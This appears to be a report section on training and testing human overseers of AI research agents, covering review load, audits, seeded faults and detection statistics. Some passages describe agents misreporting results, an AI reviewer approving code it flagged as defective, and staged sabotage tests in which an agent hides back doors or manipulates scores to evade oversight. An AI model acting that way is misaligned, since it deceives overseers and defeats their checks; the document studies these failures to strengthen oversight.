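*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes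 a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and follow-up fixes didn't increase either, which is some reassurance that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects and incidents. Silent failures are especially easy to miss this way, because nobody would think to undo a change if they hadn't noticed a fault in it.

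The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, which covered about 19% of changes before the mandate and 84% by the end. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI should take over all code review. An agent can consult the whole file, its tests, its history and the documentation together, and it gives the same attention at any hour. It can also write and test the fix. If that is right, a company that trains people to review code would be training them for a job that software already does better.

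The objection is strong when the task is finding bugs in code. A company should test it by giving qualified overseers and AI reviewers the same code with deliberately planted faults. If the AI reviewers find more faults without raising more false alarms, the company should drop line-by-line reading from the overseer's job and use that time for other work, though it would still need someone who can tell when the AI reviewers are wrong.

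The objection is weaker for accepting research results. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the decisive flaws but buried them among minor complaints. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects and improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and shared knowledge. Such exchanges help keep colleagues competent. Better models may make the decisive flaws easier to pick out, so the company should repeat the comparison with each new model.

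### Training and authorisation

The trials with journal reviewers give little reason to expect much from a general workshop. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training were better at spotting them later, but note that attempts to improve oversight have had inconsistent results. Most of the course should therefore be practice on realistic cases, with feedback after each.

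The cases can come from the company's old experiments or from experiments in which the instructor has planted faults. Old experiments are realistic, but the company knows only about the faults that somebody found. It knows where the planted faults are, but trainees may learn to recognise the instructor's style. Using both is safer, and about half of the cases should be sound so that trainees don't learn to reject everything.

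Trainees should write down what they expect, and what would make them doubt the result, before the agent's conclusion can influence them. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. Feedback should then show which evidence would have exposed the fault and how to get it, because a trainee who is just told "wrong" learns only to be more suspicious.

In the last stage, the trainee and a qualified overseer judge the same real results separately and then compare their reasons. Someone outside the trainee's team should decide whether to authorise the trainee, since a manager who is short of reviewers has a reason to pass everyone. The authorisation should state which research area, level of harm, agents and tools it covers, when it expires, and how much work its holder may accept in a day.

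A certificate could still do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Colleagues may stop questioning a result once a qualified overseer has approved it, and overseers may trust their own judgement too much. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display made people more confident when they missed errors, and a certificate might have the same effect.

A workload limit partly answers this objection. If an authorisation doesn't cover work accepted above the limit, no one can cite the certificate as evidence that a rushed approval was sound. Overseers can also record what they checked each time, so that colleagues rely on the checks instead of the title. But no study has shown that these measures prevent false assurance, and a company can't dismiss the objection until it measures how many faults its qualified overseers miss.

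### Keeping overseers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described:

- People regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- They learn to notice when they have stopped thinking critically.
- They take enforced breaks and rotate between overseeing agents and other work.
- The company plants known errors in agents' output, and a miss leads to a break, a change of task or retraining.

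The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also recommends working regularly without the system, citing pilots who must practise flying without the autopilot. It adds that overseers should have to demonstrate they can override an AI system.

These remedies follow sensibly from research on automation, but nobody has tested how much practice an overseer of research agents needs, so any figure a company chooses will be a guess at first. The company can improve it by giving different groups different amounts of practice and comparing how many seeded faults they find after six months.

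Relearning a lost skill when it is needed, as some engineers would say they can, is a reasonable plan if people notice that the skill is gone, but an overseer who can no longer recognise a bad comparison won't know that it is time to relearn. Mitchell and colleagues respond to a related argument, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine only returns documents to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that somebody must authorise as it works.

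A company also has to choose what counts as recent practice. Hours are easy to record, but overseers could accumulate them just by sitting in front of a screen. A minimum number of completed reviews is better, though overseers could meet it by choosing easy ones. Measuring how well overseers catch planted errors is the most direct method, but it is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data to judge people's general performance, and that any measure loses its value once people work to satisfy it. A company could reduce the risk of managers misusing the data by keeping the results with whoever runs the training and out of pay reviews.

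### When the model or its tools change

Courses take months to write, and the work can change substantially in that time. Kwa reports that the amount of code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A course finished in late 2025 would have prepared reviewers for less than a third of the volume they faced by the following spring.

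Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that switched from the second system to the first would need about a third more review time, and it could not predict this from the accuracy scores.

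Air traffic control has conversion training for such changes, and a company could decide in advance what sets it off:

- A new model arrives. The company runs it on a bank of old tasks and compares its faults with the previous model's. New kinds of fault lead to new practice cases, and a higher error rate leads to a lower daily limit.
- Agents get a new tool or permission, such as the ability to start training runs. Overseers learn what misuse would look like before the change takes effect.
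- The agents' records become less complete. Overseers learn to use other evidence, or the company withdraws their authority to accept work that depended on the missing records.
- An overseer misses a serious fault. If one person missed it, that person retrains. If most people would have missed it, the company needs to change the course, the tools or the time allowed.

Some of an overseer's knowledge goes out of date more slowly. Picking the best of ten runs will have the same effect with the next model, and overseers will still need to know how a script computes a score. A company can teach that knowledge in a long course and cover the typical behavior of particular models in short briefings that it rewrites for each release.

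Until overseers have had the briefing, two of them could separately judge each of the new model's results. The company would learn about new kinds of fault fairly slowly this way. If the pair found none in 60 results, up to about 5% of the model's results could still contain one, even assuming the pair would recognise it. The objection that models change faster than courses is therefore valid for knowledge about particular models. A company can't train people on failures that nobody has seen, but it can give a new model less freedom at first.

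### An illustrative profile: accepting post-training results

The following illustrative profile is for an invented researcher, Leila, who accepts results from agents running post-training experiments. No company has adopted the profile, and its numbers are judgements that a company would need to test. In post-training, developers take a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further to follow instructions, reason and behave as they intend. They often use reinforcement learning, guided by a reward score.

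| Part of the profile | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Job | Decide whether colleagues may rely on a result from an agent's post-training experiment |
| Limits | Reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models. A second overseer must agree before a result enters the recipe for the next model. Conclusions about whether a model is safe are excluded |
| Entry | Has run and analysed three post-training experiments without an agent, including one that failed |
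| Training | 24 practice cases, half of them sound, then ten real results judged alongside a qualified overseer |
| Time | Four hours a day for review, at least 90 minutes per result, and no more than two results a day |
| Work without AI | Half a day every two weeks analysing raw results, and a small experiment every quarter that takes two days |
| Staying authorised | At least 20 results judged each quarter, and supervised work after a break of more than 90 days |
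| Retraining | After a new model, a new tool, a change in the agents' records or a serious miss |

The training takes Leila 63 hours, or about eight working days, at two hours per practice case (including feedback) and 90 minutes per real result. The work without AI takes longer, at about 21 days a year, or roughly 9% of her time. Her manager can't raise the daily limit, and her pay doesn't depend on how many results she accepts.

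To qualify, Leila has to show that she can:

1. Explain what the reward measures and name ways a model could raise it without improving.
2. Use the raw records to check that both models in a comparison had the same starting point, data, settings and amount of training.
3. Say how large a gain chance could produce, and propose the cheapest experiment that would settle the matter.
4. Choose tests that would reveal whether the training damaged other abilities.
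5. Pick out anything in the agent's access records that the task didn't require.
6. State what the result doesn't establish.

In one practice case, an agent reports that a new reward raised a reasoning score from 61.0 to 62.5. The records show that the run with the new reward crashed and that the agent restarted it with the wrong stopping point, so it trained for 3,000 steps while the run with the old reward trained for 2,000. At step 2,000, the new reward's score was 60.9, so there is no sign of a gain. If Leila accepts the result, the instructor shows her the two scores at the same step and asks where else in the records she could have noticed the difference in training length.

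In another case, a change has made the model better at mathematics, but the company shouldn't adopt it as it stands because the model now invents an answer when a question leaves out necessary information. The agent tested only mathematics. Leila passes if she asks for a test with incomplete questions or for the company's standard tests of other abilities.

In a third case, the result looks suspicious but is sound. The score has jumped by six points, far more than usual, because the old reward marked many correct answers wrong. Leila should check a sample of the answers, confirm the explanation and accept the result. Rejecting it would show that a trainee has learned to distrust surprising results instead of investigating them.

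The last kind of case is a run in progress. The reward is climbing quickly while the model's answers turn into repeated phrases, and Leila has to stop the run within ten minutes. At work, she can also pause any run within her limits without asking anyone first.

Suppose a run uses 256 chips that cost $3 an hour each. Pausing it for two hours by mistake wastes about $1,500, while leaving a broken run going over a 60-hour weekend wastes about $46,000. On those figures, Leila should pause the run if she thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that it is broken.

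Leila might still hesitate to stop a run if doing so meant more paperwork than letting it continue. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may avoid doing so when they can't easily explain their doubts. She therefore writes the same short note whether she accepts a result, rejects it or stops the run.

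## Testing whether an overseer is competent

Leila, the hypothetical overseer of post-training experiments, has finished her course, and the company has to decide whether she may accept results on her own. It could use a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which looks at the EU AI Act, suggests what one might include: adequate training, awareness of her tendency to trust AI too much, and a stop button. Leila could satisfy all three and still miss every fault. The alternative is to test people by having them monitor a system for a set time, and to record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and overrule the system correctly.

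Researchers have proposed several ways for AI companies to go beyond a checklist. Some would test whether overseers understand the work. Others would test whether they find the problems in it, which an overseer can miss despite understanding the work.

### Comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors interview the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to find out whether those people understood the work when they approved it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the method in October 2026, and no company has tried it. The auditors would preferably come from outside the company, but they would work inside it for months with access to its code and plans. They would have as much technical knowledge as the company's own experts.

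Auditors first choose a contribution, meaning a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. The whole filter experiment counts as one contribution. They might pick it at random, or because it is important, nobody has audited that team lately, or there is a warning sign such as the drop in review comments per line seen in open-source projects.

The auditors then prepare without telling the researcher, reading the design, the code, the results and the records of who decided what. They can use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to run the interview and defend their verdict themselves. If the records show that people engaged closely with the work, or if little depends on it, the auditors can stop before the interview and explain why in a short report. They can't drop work they chose at random, because that would bias the statistics.

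The team hears about the audit only then. The meeting follows too soon for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The company proposes who attends, and the auditors can require other people who played a material part to attend. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work is paused until it does.

The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Contributors can use tools, including an AI assistant, to bring up a file or a graph, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. If they learned something only after approving the work, they have to say so. The auditors expect three depths of understanding:

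| Depth | What it covers | Example from the data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | How the filter decides that two documents match, and why the team chose that rule |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | How the team measured the two-point gain, and which odd results it saw |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Why removing duplicates changes what the model learns; nobody has to explain this |

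Contributors don't have to know more about the model's inner workings than the field does.

The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. It can pass conditionally, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap is in a less critical area or was left by a colleague who recently departed. The team fails if it has a single critical gap or shows a pattern of weak answers about something central.

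After a failure, the company has to pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline and no mark on their performance reviews.

Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to a review board. The board can order a second audit but should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, since the team would have time to study before a new interview. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

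### Why an audit can't certify one person

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that runs many training set-ups and automatically sends the best model to other teams. The lead tells the auditors that the ranking excludes runs that stopped early. When the auditors ask to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores for those runs with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore beat runs that finished, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change to the code and the team's first answers had been good.

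In the other case, an engineer saw a score swing by six points, repeated the run with a fresh seed on a different machine, got a normal score and reported that one. When questioned, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes because it had noticed the anomaly, could name plausible causes and had recorded its decision. Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgement calls for advice and coaching.

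A team could therefore pass while reporting its results selectively, a fault an overseer is there to catch. The rule has a good reason behind it: if auditors failed people for poor judgement, teams would have a motive to conceal anomalies, and a failure would no longer clearly mean that people had lost track of their own work. But the rule also means that passing an audit isn't evidence that Leila can find faults. Her team could also pass while she sat silently and a colleague answered every question.

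Audits might also improve oversight indirectly, because researchers who know they may soon be audited have a reason to read what their agents wrote. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

### How many audits a company needs

Suppose that a share *p* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

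1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.0075. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and auditors need 90 to reach 99%.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
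| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of catching a company where a quarter of the work would fail.

A small number of audits can reveal a problem but can't measure how widespread it is. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 29%. If all 17 teams pass, up to about 16% of the company's work could still have nobody who properly understands it.

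Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, with no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, excluding onboarding and access setup. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agree at least 90% of the time.

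However, agreement wouldn't show that the auditors were right. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot with no failures would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand their work well or the interviews might be unable to expose people who don't. A company could find out by including a few impostors, such as engineers who have had one day to study an experiment they never worked on. If the impostors pass, a real team that crammed could pass too.

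### Writing and hiding seeded faults

The hardest part of testing people with seeded (deliberately planted) faults is writing ones that resemble real mistakes.

Planting errors in manuscripts is a well-tried method in medical research. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used five published papers with ten errors inserted into each. The researchers worked from a set list of topics in statistics and research methods, and created the errors by breaking the guidelines for reporting studies. They chose older papers that the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read, and got permission from the original authors.

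The same method can show how much reviewers miss. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal altered three published trial reports, removing anything that would identify them and adding nine major errors. Reviewers found 2.6 on average. An AI company that has never planted faults in the work its reviewers check has no particular reason to assume that they do better.

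Somebody also has to decide who writes the faults. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that in the United Kingdom a contractor, not the airport, creates and manages the fictional threat images used to test baggage screeners, under a regulated national programme. An outsider would find this harder at an AI company, because writing a convincing fault in a post-training experiment takes inside knowledge. Researchers from another team could write the faults while an outside body keeps the list and the scores. As with the reactor operator examination, anyone who has seen the faults should take no part in training the people being tested. Agents could write many faults with little effort, but a test made only of those would leave out mistakes that agents don't recognise as mistakes.

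For the data filter, a realistic fault might take four steps:

1. The author takes a fault from the company's own history, such as a filter that compares only the first 200 characters of each document.
2. The author puts it into the code and reruns the whole experiment, so that the logs, graphs and report all agree. Changing only the final score would leave a mismatch, and a careful proofreader could find it without understanding the experiment.
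3. A second expert confirms that an overseer could find the fault from the available records in the time allowed.
4. Software blocks the result from entering anyone else's work, even if the overseer accepts it.

Overseers should know that the company plants faults but not when. In an announced examination, an overseer expects a fault and looks for it, so her score measures her performance when she is most alert. Hiding faults in her ordinary work tests whether she also catches them on a busy afternoon. Some secrecy is also necessary because a fault can't be used to test an overseer who has already heard about it from a colleague.

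Unannounced tests create a risk that someone who handles security alerts will mistake a real break-in for a drill. The company therefore needs a firm rule that staff treat every alert as real until the person running the test tells them otherwise.

To compare two overseers fairly, a company must test them on faults of similar difficulty. Some faults in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were so much harder than others that a manager could make almost anyone look good or bad by choosing which ones to use. A low score may also reflect bad tools. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that a poor interface or too little time can stop people from noticing a warning sign. If nearly every overseer misses a fault, the company should check what was on their screens before retraining them.

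### Why the test needs sound work too

An overseer could find every seeded fault by rejecting everything, so a test should also include sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers that used scientific code with planted defects and 69 sound pieces of code as controls. Depending on the model, the reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound code, so without the controls they would have looked like the best reviewers.

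The GPT models made 113 false rejections, each on the grounds that the code's tests were inadequate. A reviewer can nearly always ask for more tests. The researchers also had a language model check whether the reason for each rejection named the planted defect. Leila's examiners should do the same, because otherwise she could get credit for rejecting a faulty result over something harmless. They also have to check that the supposedly sound work is sound. If she finds a genuine fault that nobody planted, it should count in her favour.

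A competence test should score noticing a fault separately from acting on it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku model that accepted 28 wrong code changes, although 16 of its reviews named the defect. The researchers didn't establish why, but the model may have treated the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. A person who notices a fault and still approves the work needs different help from one who misses the fault. The first may have misunderstood the standard or felt unable to refuse, and more practice at spotting faults wouldn't solve either problem.

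The detection rate and the false alarm rate together show whether an overseer has become more skilled or only more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, separates these with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out faint signals. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well someone tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem they want before they reject something. In the simplest version of the theory:

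*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose Leila finds 80% of faults before a refresher course and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work. Her *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. After the course she finds 90% of faults but rejects 20% of sound work, so her *d′* is 1.28 − (−0.84), again 2.12. She finds more faults because she rejects more of everything, and the company could have got the same result by telling her to be stricter.

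### How far to trust a score

Suppose Leila's examination contains 20 faulty results and she finds 16. Her score is 80%, but because 20 faults are a small sample of those she could meet, the 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. If her true rate were 56%, she would have about a 2.5% chance of finding 16 or more, and if it were 94%, she would have about a 2.5% chance of finding 16 or fewer.

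A longer examination narrows the interval but quickly becomes impractical. The times below assume 90 minutes per result and as many sound results as faulty ones:

| Faults found | 95% interval for the true detection rate | Time spent judging |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 30 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 60 hours |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 300 hours |

At Leila's limit of two results a day, the middle examination takes 20 working days and the longest takes 100. A company can't measure one person's detection rate precisely, but it can separate strong overseers from weak ones. If it requires them to find 16 of 20 faults, someone who finds 90% of faults has about a 96% chance of passing, and someone who finds 60% has about a 5% chance. Someone whose true rate is 80% has only a 63% chance, so anyone who narrowly fails should get a second attempt with new faults. The company can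 also pool all its overseers' scores to learn how well they do as a group and which kinds of fault most of them miss.

The false alarm rate is just as uncertain. If Leila wrongly rejects two of the 20 sound results, her rate is 10%, with an interval from about 1% to 32%. This matters a great deal at work, where most results are sound. Suppose that 2% of the next 1,000 results are faulty and that Leila performs exactly as she did in the examination:

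| | Examination | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results | 20 | 20 |
| Sound results | 20 | 980 |
| Faulty results she flags | 16 | 16 |
| Sound results she flags | 2 | 98 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 89% | 14% |

Leila is as good as before, but now about six of every seven results she sends back have nothing wrong with them. Researchers who keep getting sound work returned may stop taking her objections seriously. Her reviews still reduce the share of faulty results from 2% to about 0.5%, or four of the 886 she accepts. Whether that justifies 98 false alarms depends on how much harm a fault would do. It probably does for a test of whether a model is safe, but probably not for a chart.

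A second overseer could check everything Leila flags. If the colleague has the same two rates and makes mistakes independently, about 13 real faults and 10 false alarms remain flagged, so more than half the flags are right. But the colleague also wrongly overrules Leila on about three real faults. Two people with the same training would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

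The calculation may also overstate how many faults Leila will catch at work if half the results in her examination are faulty, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Airport screeners who seldom see a weapon, for example, become more willing to let a bag through. Hiding faults in her ordinary work avoids this problem but is slow. If one result in 20 contains a seeded fault and she judges two results a day, she will take 200 working days to judge 20 seeded faults.

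### Real misses and staged sabotage

Seeded faults can only include errors that someone has thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from real faults, as part of a set of 14 measures of how AI is changing AI research. A company would randomly sample agents' work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it would note what kind of human review took place and how much AI helped with it. It would then track which items turned out to have defects, how serious these were and how long they went unnoticed.

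If many serious defects survive close review, the company has learned something it could not have learned from an examination. Those defects are also good material for the next set of seeded faults. But a retrospective counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds. Chan and colleagues warn that the checks that find defects later may work less well on agents' errors than on people's, and that experts can disagree about whether a scientific analysis is defective. I wouldn't use these records to rank individual overseers, because one who judges difficult, heavily used results will appear to miss more defects than one whose results nobody looks at again.

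Chan and colleagues also propose testing whether a company's oversight would catch an agent that is trying to do harm. In a closed copy of the company's systems, an AI system follows instructions to sabotage an experiment, hide a back door in the code or manipulate test scores. The company reports the share of attempts that its oversight catches.

Instructing an agent to attempt sabotage differs from seeding an ordinary fault because the agent can conceal what it did. An overseer who reliably finds honest mistakes may do badly against deception. But the score reflects the monitoring software, the access controls and the staff together, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal emphasises the automated part. To learn how well its overseers perform, a company would have to record which attempts a person caught after the software had missed them. The test also doesn't show whether agents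 would attempt sabotage without instructions.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who oversees AI must keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They divide it into three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another:

- Verification is the ability to test an AI system's output and find unsupported steps, even when it reads well.
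- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without an AI summary.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or pass the decision on.

Overseers don't have to be able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget a language's syntax but still has to know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues suggest short, regular checks without AI help. For software engineers, these include diagnosing a planted bug and tracing the causes of a past incident. If someone falls below the minimum, the organisation should redesign how that person works with the AI, narrow the role or give the responsibility to somebody else.

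Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once the overseer's understanding drops below a threshold. As long as the AI is usually right, its correct work hides what the person has forgotten, and the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring where the threshold lies for any job. Whether the decline is steady or sudden would affect how often to test overseers. An annual test would show a steady decline in time, but a sudden collapse could come a month after a good result.

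I think an examination with seeded faults should allow Leila her usual tools, because the company cares about how many faults she finds with them. An overseer who works well with an AI reviewer may be more useful than one who does better alone. Even if Leila will always have AI at work, there is still reason to test her without it. She sometimes has to decide whether the AI reviewer is wrong, and she can't do that if her only understanding of the experiment came from the reviewer. A company could give her both tests and compare the results.

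### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it measures | Cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Whether a team understood its own work when it approved it | About 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours each, as estimated for the pilot | Cramming, rehearsing answers or getting hidden help from AI |
| Examination with seeded faults | One person's detection and false alarm rates when expecting faults | 60 hours of judging for 20 faulty and 20 sound results, plus writing the faults | Passing the faults on to colleagues, or learning to recognise the author's style |
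| Seeded faults in ordinary work | The same rates in normal conditions | Little judging each week, but many months to collect a useful number, and safeguards to keep the faults out of real work | Tip-offs, or taking care only with work that looks planted |
| Retrospective review | Real faults that got past reviewers | Long-term tracking and a serious search for defects | Not looking very hard, or recording serious defects as minor |
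| Staged sabotage | Whether staff and software together stop a hostile agent | A realistic closed copy of the company's systems | Using a weak attacker, or attacks that the software already recognises |
| Unaided checks of minimum understanding | Whether a person can verify, reconstruct and stop work without AI | Short sessions, repeated regularly | Giving stock answers that satisfy the form |

Lin and colleagues describe how checks of understanding turn into box-ticking. If an organisation rewards speed, people learn the shortest answer that lets them continue, which Lin and colleagues regard as a rational response to the incentives. They recommend asking task-specific questions only when the work is new, uncertain or important, and having managers count time spent on verification as good performance.

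The company can also game all of these tests. It could plant easier faults each year and report a rising detection rate, or show auditors only its most careful teams. An outside body could make this harder by keeping some faults in reserve and using them again on a new group of overseers a year later. If the company's own scores rise while scores on the reserved faults stay the same, its test has probably become easier.
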